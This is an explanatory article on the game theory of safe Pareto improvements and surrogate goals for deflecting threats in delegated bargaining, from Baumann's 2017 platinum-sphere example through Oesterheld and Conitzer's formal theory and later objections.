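# Safe Pareto improvements: Oesterheld and Conitzer's research on delegated bargaining

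## Threats, surrogate goals and the problem of delegation, 2016 to 2020

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how a game is played that is certain to leave every player at least as well off, whatever would have happened without it. The players delegate their decisions to representatives, such as hired negotiators or software agents, and make the change by altering the representatives' instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) developed the formal theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and it grew out of less formal work on how to make threats harmless.

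### When both sides insist

Two parties who want the same thing can each demand it. If one demands and the other yields, the dispute ends at the yielder's expense. If both demand, they may land in a war or a lawsuit that costs each of them more than yielding would have. The usual model is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives it these payoffs, with Player 1's number first in each cell:

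| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1 drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Chicken has two obvious equilibria, in which one player drives on and the other swerves. In a third, each player drives on with probability one tenth, so driving on and swerving have the same expected payoff of −0.1, and the players crash one time in a hundred.

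A Pareto improvement is a change that makes no player worse off, and it is strict if at least one player gains. Every other cell of the table is a strict Pareto improvement on the crash. But none of those three cells is a Pareto improvement on another, since any move between them makes one driver worse off. So the drivers can agree that the crash is bad and still disagree about what should replace it. Game theorists use the term "equilibrium selection" for the problem of which equilibrium to play, and it makes even simple comparisons between games hard. Suppose someone can decide whether Alice and Bob play Chicken or receive five dollars each. As *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) points out, the better choice depends on how Alice and Bob would resolve the Chicken game, and the theory does not settle that.

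### Programs that read each other

Commitment can help players avoid some bad outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with Clifton's numbers, two players get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating, meaning that a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. Both therefore defect, though both would prefer mutual cooperation.

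In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) let players submit computer programs instead of actions, with each program able to read the other's text before choosing. Consider the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". If both players submit it, each gets −1. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most −2. Neither gains by deviating, so the pair is a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game of submitting programs. Oesterheld and Conitzer trace the idea to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. The equilibrium is fragile, because two programs written with the same intent will both defect if their wording differs at all. Oesterheld (2018) set out to fix this weakness in *Robust program equilibrium*.

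The same approach does not resolve Chicken, even if the programs work perfectly. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least their threat point, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the Chicken table the threat point is −1, which a player gets by swerving when the opponent is sure to drive on. Programs can therefore hold both players to swerving, but they can equally well hold Player 2 to swerving while Player 1 drives on, so the players can still disagree about who should yield when they choose which programs to submit.

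A further difficulty is that players must know what would happen by default before they can offer a Pareto improvement on it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is dominant, so both players defect without the programs. In Chicken, the players may have incompatible expectations about the default. If each is confident that their own representative will drive on and the other's will swerve, each expects a payoff of 1, but no outcome in the table gives the two of them more than 0 in total. Any deal then looks like a loss to at least one of them. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that if both players could calculate the value of the default and got the same answer, they could commit to a mixture of efficient outcomes that improved on it. But players often hire representatives because they cannot make this calculation themselves.

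Clifton sketched a solution in which each party commits to carrying out its threat only if the other rejects a particular split of the prize. They choose the split so that each does better than in the equilibrium where both randomise. This works if both accept that equilibrium as the baseline and use the same rule for choosing among the splits that beat it. Clifton concedes that the scheme is brittle because it depends on these conditions. Each party also has a reason to commit before the other does, like a driver in a game of Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window first. Clifton, following Daniel Kokotajlo, calls this a commitment race.

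### A sphere of platinum

Oesterheld's early proposal kept the parties' demands the same but changed what is destroyed when those demands conflict. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* dates the proposal to unpublished work in 2016 at that organisation, which studies how to reduce suffering and was then called the Foundational Research Institute. Tobias Baumann, a colleague there, published the first account in 2017 and coined the term "surrogate goal". Oesterheld presented the research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 and at a research retreat in May 2019.

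In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays. Before he does, Alice adopts a new goal and now cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob learns of this and sees that threatening to make the sphere would work at least as well as threatening her life, so he threatens to make it unless she pays. Alice takes this as seriously as she would have taken the death threat, and she may well pay. If she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

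Clifton's agenda puts numbers on a game of this shape. In the table Alice's payoff comes first, measured by what she cared about originally:

| | Bob threatens her life | Bob threatens the sphere | Bob makes no threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice's side gives in** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice's side refuses** | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 | 0, 0 |

Without the middle column, the game has two pure-strategy equilibria. Either Bob threatens and Alice gives in, or Alice would refuse and Bob makes no threat. The two sides may play their parts of different equilibria, so that Bob threatens and Alice refuses, which gives Alice −10 and Bob −2. With the middle column, Alice's representative counts the sphere as a loss of 10, the same as Alice's death. Threatening the sphere instead of Alice's life gives Bob the same payoff if the representative gives in and a slightly better one (−1.9 instead of −2)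 if the representative refuses. Clifton concludes that a rational Bob would never threaten Alice's life. Strictly, Bob would be indifferent if he were certain of being paid, but any doubt would make him prefer to threaten the sphere. Alice now loses nothing if the threat fails.

The device does nothing about extortion itself. Alice still loses 5 whenever her side gives in, as Baumann acknowledged.

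Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, reached a similar idea independently and rejected it. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* describes an AI that knows human values so well that an extortionist, or an error that flipped the sign of its goals, could steer it towards the worst outcome by those values. One could give the AI a second goal, under which the worst possible event is the creation of a piece of paper bearing a certain string of characters. Extortionists would then threaten to produce the paper. Yudkowsky objected that the AI would leave this goal out of its successor, because it would see that nobody has any reason to write the string except that the AI minds. Baumann replied that the agent could also value keeping its modified goals, but admitted in a footnote that nobody knew quite how to build such a commitment. Baumann also thought that an agent that chooses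 a whole policy in advance would avoid the problem, because it would act as though the surrogate goal mattered whenever that was the best policy.

### What the surrogate has to be like

Baumann wrote that most choices of surrogate goal would fail. A new goal should not distract Alice from her old ones, so Baumann chose an odd object, the sphere, which she will almost never encounter unless somebody is threatening her. Better still, she could mind the sphere only when someone makes it to carry out a threat. That requires a reliable way to tell threats from offers of trade, which Baumann thought quite difficult.

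The surrogate must also draw threats away from the original goal. "Prevent murder" would be a useless surrogate for Alice, since a death threat targets both goals. Even with the sphere, Bob might also threaten her life to make the threat as large as possible. To address this, Baumann proposed letting the harm grow with the size of the sphere, so that Bob can raise the stakes by threatening to create a bigger one.

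Bob also has to believe that Alice has the new goal. Once she really does dread platinum spheres, she would rather nobody knew, so she does better to announce the change before making it. If Bob thinks the announcement is a ruse, he threatens her life as he would have done anyway, and she is no worse off.

Baumann's condition of threatener-neutrality requires that the surrogate make threats neither more nor less attractive. If it makes them less attractive, threateners lose out and may punish Alice for adopting it. They would aim the punishment at her original goal, since she still cares about that goal when she decides whether to adopt the surrogate. If it makes threats more attractive, she invites extortion. Neutrality is hard to maintain because the cost of making a sphere changes with the price of platinum, while the cost of murder does not.

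Surrogate goals may also fail when several people share the original goal. Suppose Alice's relatives also want her alive, and each adopts a different surrogate. A threat to make Alice's sphere now frightens only Alice, whereas a threat to her life frightens the whole family, so Bob may go back to threatening her life. Baumann suggested that everyone use a common mapping that assigns similar surrogates to similar goals. But no one had a way to coordinate on such a mapping, and some agents might gain by departing from it.

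### The price of private information

Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) named two main obstacles, the first of which was private information. If Alice knew exactly what Bob would have to give up for each threat, she could make the sphere only slightly more attractive to him than her life and concede almost nothing. Because she doesn't know, she has to make the sphere considerably more attractive to be reasonably sure that he picks it, and that strengthens his bargaining position.

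Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) worked out the trade-off. The threat is serious only because of private information. If everyone knew that Bob would lose more than he gained by carrying it out, Alice could safely refuse. If she thinks he might benefit from doing so, for example by gaining a reputation, she gives in when the ransom is smaller than the harm multiplied by the probability that he would carry out the threat.

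With a surrogate in place, Bob threatens whichever target he would lose less by harming. Alice's gain is the probability that he carries out a threat, times the harm she would have suffered, times the probability that he prefers the surrogate. Baumann calculated her loss using the Nash bargaining solution, the settlement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. It sets the ransom at α(T − C)/2, where T is the harm to Alice, C is Bob's loss from carrying out the threat, and α, between 0 and 1, is the threat's credibility. Each unit by which the surrogate lowers C therefore adds α/2 to the ransom.

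In Baumann's example, Bob's payoffs from the two threats are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If their averages are equal, he picks the surrogate half the time, and its expected advantage to him (counted as zero when he prefers the original target) is 0.56. If the surrogate's average is 2 higher, he picks it 92% of the time, but the expected advantage rises to 2.05, so the bargaining loss more than triples while deflection less than doubles. For some values of the harm and the credibility, no surrogate is worth adopting. A surrogate can still be worthwhile when the harm is extreme, which is the case that motivated the proposal.

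A companion note, Baumann's *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (2019), dropped the assumption of private information and supposed only that Bob is unsure how vulnerable Alice is on each goal. If Bob mainly fears targeting a goal she hardly cares about, uncertainty about the surrogate goal makes it a less attractive target, and Alice must appear much more vulnerable on it to compensate. This problem is realistic because Bob is likely to be less sure how much Alice cares about a newly invented goal than how much she wants to live.

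The other obstacle in the 2018 post is that two of Baumann's conditions conflict. People infer what others value from what they do, and Alice looks both ways before crossing the road but spends nothing on preventing platinum spheres. The less the surrogate goal interferes with her life, the less reason Bob has to believe she holds it. She could waste some resources on sphere prevention to convince him. Baumann's preferred solution was an agent whose goals others can inspect directly, which might be possible with advanced AI systems but is not possible with people.

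### From a trick to a theory

Clifton's agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in January 2020, made surrogate goals part of a wider research programme on preventing destructive conflict between advanced AI systems. Clifton sought "peaceful bargaining strategies" that avoid conflict and that rational agents would prefer to strategies that lead to it. Section 4.2, based on notes by Oesterheld, offered surrogate goals as one candidate. A footnote names a forerunner, the sociologist Werner Raub, who in 1990 studied how players might change their preferences to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

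The section mostly lists open questions. One was how a machine-learning system would come to adopt a suitable surrogate goal. Another was whether Alice, having adopted an aversion to spheres as her surrogate goal, might adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, and then a third, offering Bob better terms each time. It was also unclear whether agents that can read one another's source code would arrive at surrogate goals unprompted. Clifton called developing "appropriate theoretical models" a crucial step towards answering such questions.

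One item on the list is that the representative must be as likely to give in to threats against the sphere as Alice would have been to threats against her life. Suppose Alice would refuse four death threats in five. By the numbers in the table, Bob then expects −0.6 from threatening her and leaves her alone. If her representative refused only half the threats against the sphere, Bob would expect 1.55 from making one. The surrogate would then lead to extortion that Alice would otherwise have avoided, and her payoff would fall from 0 to −2.5. Even if the refusal rates match exactly, the surrogate can still invite a threat, because Bob loses slightly less when a threat against the sphere fails. He threatens Alice's life only if she refuses less than 71.4% of the time, but he threatens the sphere if her representative refuses less than 72.5% of the time.

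"As likely" is a claim about probabilities, and players in games like Chicken may have no probabilities they trust. They could perhaps still say that a representative would treat two games alike because the games have the same structure, whatever that treatment turned out to be. Baumann and Clifton had both relied on a similar idea, but neither had stated it as an assumption that could be used in a proof. A formal theory also had to cover disputes in which both parties make demands, not just one-sided threats, and explain why either party would stick to the new instructions when the other had done so.

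## How a safe Pareto improvement works: the papers of 2021 and 2022

Oesterheld and Conitzer explain their theory through a dispute over oil. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want to annex the desert that lies between them. Each can demand the desert or refrain, and each can raise an army or do without one. In this Demand Game, DM stands for demanding with the military and DL for demanding by sending only the country's leader. RM means giving up the desert but keeping an army to defend the border, and RL means giving it up without raising an army. Aliceland's payoff comes first in each cell:

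| | Bobbesia: DM | Bobbesia: RM | Bobbesia: DL | Bobbesia: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: DM** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: RM** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: DL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: RL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both armies invade the desert, they fight a war and each country gets -3. If both leaders only demand it, nobody fights and each country gets 1. A country with an army can overrun one without, so each country does better with an army whatever the other does.

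Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, led by Alice in Aliceland and by Bob in Bobbesia, because it trusts the commission's judgement more than its own. By default, each parliament tells its commission to do the best it can for the country. Both commissions then raise armies, and if neither yields, the countries go to war.

### Replacing the war

DM and RM strictly dominate DL and RL, so only the four cells in the top left corner matter by default. The parliaments can improve on this by changing both commissions' instructions together. Each commission must now choose between DL and RL, and its parliament rewards it according to the following table instead of the country's real payoffs:

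| | Bob: DL | Bob: RL |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: DL** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Alice: RL** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are those of the top left corner of the original game. Alice and Bob therefore face the same problem as before, with DL in place of DM and RL in place of RM. If they treat the two problems alike, each outcome they would have reached by default has a counterpart under the new instructions:

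| Default outcome | Countries' real payoffs | New outcome | Countries' real payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM, DM | −3, −3 | DL, DL | 1, 1 |
| DM, RM | 2, 0 | DL, RL | 2, 0 |
| RM, DM | 0, 2 | RL, DL | 0, 2 |
| RM, RM | 1, 1 | RL, RL | 1, 1 |

Only the first row changes. When both sides insist, Alice and Bob receive the reward they would have received for a war, but the countries have had only a quarrel between their leaders.

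The commissions have to dislike that quarrel as much as a war, just as Alice had to dread the platinum sphere as much as death. Suppose the parliaments banned armies but kept the real payoffs. Demanding would then strictly dominate refraining, since it yields 1 instead of 0 against a country that demands and 2 instead of 1 against a country that refrains. Both commissions would demand, and each country would get 1. That is better than war, but the ban might leave a country worse off, since it might have won the desert and got 2 without the ban.

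With the altered rewards, neither parliament needs to know what the commissions would have done by default. If each commission would have played DM a quarter of the time, as in the game's only symmetric equilibrium, war would have broken out one time in sixteen. The new instructions then raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. If Alice would always have demanded and Bob would always have yielded, the new instructions leave both countries' payoffs unchanged.

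### The definition

Let G be the original game and Π(G) the outcome when the representatives play it. The players can also have their representatives play a subset game S, which offers some or all of the actions in G and may reward the representatives differently. S is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on G if, with certainty,

u(Π(S)) ≥ u(Π(G))

for every player, where u stands for the players' own payoffs and not the representatives' rewards. The SPI is strict if at least one player also has some probability of doing better.

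This is more demanding than a rise in everyone's expected payoff. S must turn out at least as well as G under every idea a player has about how the representatives make decisions. Oesterheld and Conitzer set this standard because players who delegate may have no probabilities they trust for how the default would turn out. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk with known odds. Without probabilities, a player can still prefer an option that is never worse and sometimes better.

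The theory also assumes that representatives have no interests that conflict with the players'. Most economic work on delegation, by contrast, is about how to control an agent with conflicting interests.

### Matching the outcomes of two games

The argument about the desert relied on a claim about what the same commissions would do in two games. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a claim an outcome correspondence. A function Φ assigns to each outcome of G a set of outcomes of another game, G′, and the correspondence holds if Π(G′) is certain to lie in Φ(Π(G)). In other words, if the representatives would play outcome a in G, then in G′ they would play one of the outcomes in Φ(a).

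If Φ(a) contains every outcome of G′, the claim is trivially true. If it contains only one outcome, the claim is precise. If it is empty, the claim implies that the representatives never play a. A correspondence from G to G′ can be reversed to give one from G′ to G. It can also be combined with a correspondence from G′ to a third game to give one from G to the third game.

By Theorem 3, S is an SPI on G exactly when there is a Pareto-improving correspondence Φ from G to S, in which every outcome in Φ(a) is at least as good for every player as the outcome a of G. Such a correspondence guarantees that whatever happens in S is at least as good for everyone as what would have happened in G, so S is an SPI. Conversely, suppose S is an SPI, and let Φ(a) be the set of all outcomes of S that are at least as good as a for everyone. If playing G would result in a, the outcome of S is certain to lie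 in Φ(a), so Φ is the required correspondence.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and it cannot show which correspondences hold for real representatives. It is useful in practice because players can establish an SPI by chaining together small claims about how their representatives behave. Oesterheld and Conitzer use two kinds of claim.

### Two assumptions about representatives

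Assumption 1 is that representatives never play strictly dominated actions, and that removing such an action from the game does not change what they play. Applying this assumption repeatedly leaves only DM and RM in the Demand Game. Game theorists rarely dispute this kind of elimination, but it can fail if the representatives play the game repeatedly or can make commitments of their own. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, a representative might cooperate to encourage future cooperation.

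Oesterheld and Conitzer could not extend the assumption to weakly dominated actions, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. In some games, removing such actions in one order leaves a single outcome, and removing them in another order leaves a different one. The extended assumption would then rule out every outcome. The order of removal does not affect the result when the actions are strictly dominated.

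Assumption 2 concerns isomorphic games, which are the same except for the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Formally, an isomorphism Φ pairs the actions of the two games so that each player's payoffs satisfy uᵢ(a) = λᵢuᵢ′(Φ(a)) + cᵢ, with λᵢ positive. Under Assumption 2, the representatives play two isomorphic games in matching ways if neither game contains strictly dominated actions. This justifies the step from DM and RM to DL and RL.

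Two games may be isomorphic in more than one way. Rock–Paper–Scissors is isomorphic to itself if Rock becomes Paper, Paper becomes Scissors and Scissors becomes Rock, but it would be absurd to infer that a representative who plays Rock in the game plays Paper in the same game. The assumption therefore requires only that one of the possible isomorphisms describes the representatives' behaviour. The players need not know which one, because Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if one isomorphism between two games is Pareto-improving, all of them are.

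The restriction to games without dominated actions also prevents a contradiction. For example, two versions of Rock–Paper–Scissors could each add a dominated option of resigning. A player who resigns pays the opponent $10 if the opponent played Rock in the first version, or Paper in the second. The only isomorphism between the two versions maps Rock to Paper, so without the restriction, a representative who plays Rock in the first would have to play Paper in the second. But removing the dominated option turns both versions into ordinary Rock–Paper–Scissors, so by Assumption 1 a representative who plays Rock in one plays Rock in the other.

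The two assumptions are not always enough to derive improvements that seem obvious. Suppose Aliceland has a second way to invade, DM′, whose payoffs equal those of DM against an armed opponent but differ slightly against an unarmed one. Three actions now survive for Aliceland, and the two unarmed actions cannot stand in for all three. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that also allowing players to delete duplicate actions would restore the usual SPI.

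### Labels, and a book of games

One objection to Assumption 2 is that names and settings affect how people play. Thomas Schelling's work on focal points showed that people often coordinate on whichever option stands out, even when the payoffs give no reason to prefer it. Similarly, even if two games give Alice the same payoffs, she might insist more readily in the one where the worst result is a quarrel between leaders than in the one where it is a war.

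Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that relevant context should count as part of the description of the game. Two games with different contexts would then not be isomorphic, unless the players also carried the context over from one to the other. Their theory assumes that no such context exists. The theorems hold under this assumption, but in practice players have to make sure that the new game seems the same to their representatives as the old one.

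To show that representatives could satisfy both assumptions at once, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each representative owns a book of games. Each page describes a game without strictly dominated actions and recommends an action to the book's owner. Every game without strictly dominated actions is isomorphic to exactly one game in the book. To play any game, a representative removes the strictly dominated actions, finds the page that matches the remaining game, and translates the recommended action back into the original game. If there are several ways to translate, all the representatives choose among them by the same fixed rule.

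Such representatives satisfy Assumption 1 because deleting a dominated action from a game does not change the page it leads to, and Assumption 2 because isomorphic games lead to the same page. Alice's book and Bob's book describe the same games but may contain incompatible advice, so the assumptions do not rule out war. If a game calls for a random choice, the printer makes it when producing the book, because an SPI has to be an improvement with certainty. If Alice decided by tossing a coin, the coin would have to land the same way in both games.

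The argument is an informal sketch and shows only that the assumptions are compatible. Whether actual negotiators or software agents behave like owners of such books is an empirical question.

### Making the instructions stick

Aliceland cannot safely adopt its new instructions alone. If its commission may choose only DL or RL, Bobbesia can send an army and get 5, leaving Aliceland with −5. Each country's instructions must therefore depend on the other's. Like Tennenholtz, Oesterheld and Conitzer use programs that read each other, but they add a command that tells the representative to play a given game as well as it can. The player who writes the program doesn't need to know how the representative will play.

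Each player submits a program that checks whether everyone has submitted that same program. If they have, it plays game S. If some player has submitted anything else, it holds that player to their threat point, also called the minimax payoff. The program compares the programs' text because they could get stuck in an endless loop if each first had to run the other to find out what it would do.

By Theorem 1, every SPI is the result of some program equilibrium if default play gives each player at least their minimax payoff. A player who deviates gets at most their minimax payoff. This is no more than they would get from default play, and the SPI gives them at least as much as default play does, so nobody gains by deviating.

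The proof states the condition in terms of expected payoffs, which players cannot calculate without probabilities. They do not need to in the Demand Game, where the minimax payoff is 0 because a country facing an invasion can always defend its borders and give up the desert. Every outcome under the new instructions gives both countries at least 0, so the programs form an equilibrium no matter how badly the default would have gone.

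Human representatives could work under contracts that refer to each other, so that Alice's pay follows the new table only if Bob's contract has a matching clause. Software agents could use smart contracts, which are programs on a public blockchain, where anyone can check them. Either way, Theorem 1 shows only that an SPI is stable once both players have chosen it. Some other program equilibria favour one side, as some equilibria in Chicken do.

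Raub's 1990 work also has players alter preferences, but the altered preferences serve as a commitment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's representative comes to prefer cooperating if and only if the other cooperates. Raub also assumes that the default outcome is known, whereas Oesterheld and Conitzer designed SPIs for players who cannot predict it.

### When only one player can commit

In the conference paper of 2021, both players change their representatives' instructions. The longer version, published in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* in October 2022, added unilateral SPIs, in which only one player does so. It also added the book of games, allowed for different payoff scales in Assumption 2, restricted that assumption to games without dominated actions, and changed the Demand Game. In the conference paper, each country lost 5 in a war, so when the other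 country invaded, invading was no better than being unarmed. DM therefore did not strictly dominate DL or RL, though RM did.

The Temptation Game shows the simplest unilateral SPI. Player 1 can give in to a temptation (T) or refrain (R). In Oesterheld and Conitzer's story for a larger version of the game, each player has a robot, and the temptation is to steal a resource that the robots share. Player 2's robot can control access tightly (C) or leave it free (F).

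| | Player 2: C | Player 2: F |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: T** | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |
| **Player 1: R** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

Stealing (T) strictly dominates refraining (R), so Player 1's representative steals. Player 2's representative expects this and chooses control, so Player 1 gets 1 and Player 2 gets 2. If Player 1 instead orders her representative to refrain, Player 2's representative does best by allowing free access, and both players get 4.

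Player 1 needs no new theory to do this, since an ordinary commitment to one action is enough. The Complicated Temptation Game adds a choice that she does not know how to make. The robots must also each choose between two projects, and they work better on the same one, but the players disagree about which. By default, Robot 1 steals and Robot 2 controls access. If Player 1 commits her robot to refrain, Robot 2 allows free access. With the payoffs from the December 2021 draft, the results are:

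| Projects of Robot 1 and Robot 2 | Default: steal and control | After the commitment: refrain and free access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

Both players gain in every row, but only if the robots choose the same projects as they would by default. Player 2's payoff rises by 1 each time, so Robot 2's incentives stay the same. Player 1's rises by 2 in the second row and by 1 elsewhere, which could lead the robots to choose a different project. To prevent this, Player 1 also tells her robot to value the new outcomes at the old numbers, 2, 1, 1 and 4. The choice of project is then isomorphic to the original one, and the commitment is an SPI. In the journal version, Player 1 prefers Project 1 instead, but the argument is the same.

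If only one player can commit, she may see no reason to care about the other player's default payoff. With these numbers, she could order her robot to refrain and work on Project 2. Robot 2's best response would be to join it, which would give her 5, the most she can get after refraining. Player 2 would get 3, though he might have got 4 by default.

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this view is right for many situations, but they argue that the other player may retaliate instead of making the best of an unfair commitment. They cite the Ultimatum Game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Standard theory predicts that the responder will accept almost any offer, yet in experiments people often divide the money equally. A sense of fairness or the wish for a reputation for resisting coercion can work like a commitment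 to punish. An SPI gives the other player no such reason to retaliate, because it never leaves them worse off than the default.

### How hard it is to find one

An SPI may be harder to see in a large game than in the Demand Game. Theorem 9 shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether a game has a non-trivial SPI that follows from the two assumptions, even with two players and even if the SPI must be strict or unilateral. Players can check a proposed SPI quickly, but nobody knows a method for deciding quickly in every case whether one exists. Such a method could also be used to solve a large class of other hard problems quickly.

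The obvious way to find an SPI when both players can change their instructions is to remove all strictly dominated actions and then try every way of replacing the surviving actions with actions from the original game. A replacement works if it makes no outcome worse for anyone. In the Demand Game, each country has two surviving actions and four possible replacements, so there are 12 assignments per country and 144 in total. Only two work, one that changes nothing and the SPI described above.

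In general, solving the problem takes time of order mˡ at most, where m is the number of actions in the original game, counted over all players, and l is the number that survive. For the Demand Game, m is 8 and l is 4. This bound grows exponentially with l but only polynomially with m when l is fixed, so a very large game is manageable if few of its actions survive.

To prove that finding an SPI is hard, Oesterheld and Conitzer start from subgraph isomorphism, a problem already known to be NP-complete. The task is to decide whether a small network of points and links fits inside a larger one, so that every link in the small network lands on a link in the large one. They construct a game whose surviving actions represent the small network and whose dominated actions represent the large one. Some of the payoffs are 1 where two points are linked and 0 where they are not. Replacing an outcome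 worth 1 with one worth 0 would make a player worse off, so an SPI has to send links to links, and finding one means fitting the small network into the large one.

These results apply to games written out as full payoff tables. Oesterheld and Conitzer suspect that the problem is even harder for games described by compact formulas. The problem becomes easier if the players can invent symbolic actions and decide what each combination leads to, because they can then replace one bad outcome without finding a match for the whole game.

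## Whether self-interested players would adopt one: objections and replies since 2021

An SPI leaves no player worse off than the default, but a player might still decline to take part. Theorem 1 covers only players who have already submitted the same program. A player who is still deciding may fear that the others will bargain harder if they know that conflict has become less harmful, or that they will hold out for a different SPI. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats both as open problems in its 2026 research agenda, and the first dates back to 2021, the year of the conference paper.

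### The merchant and the bandits

In 2021 the researcher Vojta Kovarik argued that the mere availability of SPIs can change how people bargain. In his example, a caravan carries $10 worth of profit past a band of bandits. Each side spends $1 on food, though bandits who leave the caravan alone can forage for theirs. If the bandits ambush the caravan and it gives in, $2 of goods gets trampled and the two sides split the rest, for a payoff of 3 each. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys the goods and injures both sides, for a payoff of −2 each. Kovarik assumes that by default the bandits attack and the caravan gives in.

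Under the SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as if they were armed, which leaves both sides better off whether the caravan would have given in or resisted. If it would have given in, nothing gets trampled and each side gets 4 instead of 3. If it would have resisted, it keeps its goods and gets 9, while the bandits lose only what they spent on food and get −1 instead of −2.

Kovarik then looks at the decisions that come before the journey. The merchant who owns the caravan orders it to give in or to resist, and the bandit leader decides whether to use the SPI. The merchant is always willing to use it, and the bandits always make a demand. The merchant's payoff comes first:

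| | Bandits refuse the SPI | Bandits use the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| **Merchant orders the caravan to give in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Merchant orders the caravan to resist** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Whatever the merchant orders, the bandit leader gains 1 by using the SPI. The merchant can work this out, and against unarmed bandits she does better to resist, getting 9 rather than 4. The game's only equilibrium therefore gives the merchant 9 and the bandits −1, whereas the bandits would get 3 without the SPI. The SPI still improves on the default for each order the merchant might give, but it also changes which order she gives, because she would not dare to resist armed bandits.

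If the bandits can take up farming for a payoff of 1, they will, and the caravan will pass in peace. Few readers will feel sorry for the bandits, so Kovarik replaces them with rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters. A merchant who travels without the rangers there gets −1. The rangers foresee that the merchant will refuse to pay them, so they leave for a payoff of 1, and she stays at home and gets 0. Without the SPI, each would have received 3.

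The merchant may do this without planning to, since someone who learns that SPIs are common may gradually start hiring tougher negotiators without noticing. Competition may also favour those who happen to have done so. Kovarik concluded that an SPI works fully as intended only if, outside the situation it covers, everyone behaves as though SPIs did not exist. The outcome can be better than in the table's single encounter if the two sides meet repeatedly. The bandits can then use the SPI and threaten to take up arms if the merchant ever resists, which can sustain the payoffs of 4 and 4. However, if the merchant can see the bandits' decision before she gives her order, the bandits do best to refuse the SPI, because she then has to give in.

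Oesterheld replied that the problem was familiar but that the assumption behind SPIs is not so unrealistic. The problem is real for someone who plans to hand their affairs to an AI with a surrogate goal in 20 years, because the plan may change many of their decisions in the meantime. It does not arise if an agent changes its own goals at once, since the new goals then guide all its later decisions. It also may not arise in an isolated interaction. Oesterheld imagines two people who each send a lawyer to a meeting, with a contract that makes the lawyers' entire pay proportional to the payoffs of the SPI's game. A client may beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer earns more by ignoring the plea. Kovarik's merchant would likewise have to reward the leader of her caravan as though the bandits were armed. The leader would then have good reason to disregard her order, since giving in would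 bring him 3 and resisting −2.

The contract does not cover the choice of lawyer, so a client who knows that a clash will do little harm might hire a more aggressive one. Oesterheld doubted that clients can easily tell how aggressive lawyers are, and thought that many would hire their usual lawyer. Kovarik suspected that people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise. Neither had evidence, and Oesterheld acknowledged that his paper with Conitzer had said little about when the assumption is realistic. After this exchange, the case for SPIs is strongest where the representative's character is already fixed, or where the player delegates every decision that affects the dispute.

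### Which improvement?

Even players who trust one another not to bargain harder may want different SPIs. Suppose two drivers in Chicken can agree in advance to override a crash, which would give each of them a payoff of −10. One SPI makes Player 2 swerve whenever both would have driven on, so Player 1 gets 1 and Player 2 gets −1. Another makes Player 1 swerve instead. Each driver prefers the SPI in which the other swerves, and if both insist, they have no SPI and they crash. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the SPI selection problem, and it looks a lot like the problem that SPIs were supposed to relieve.

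They answered in the 2022 paper that a player can benefit even if she is compliant. She can submit an instruction that accepts whatever SPI the other player demands, as long as no further SPI would improve on it. In Chicken, her worst outcome in place of a crash is then −1, which is 9 better than the crash, though the other player gains more.

How much a compliant player gains depends on how much worse conflict is than surrender. In another of Kovarik's games, two friends go out together, and each wants to be the cool one while the other plays the wingman. The cool one gets 3 and the wingman gets 0. Two wingmen get 1 each, and if both friends try to be cool, they both get 0. A compliant player who agrees to be the wingman whenever they would have clashed gets 0, the same as she would have got from the clash. The friends still have to bargain over how to divide the gain, and a range of divisions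 can be an equilibrium. If they expect to go out again, one may refuse a good SPI in the hope of a better offer next time.

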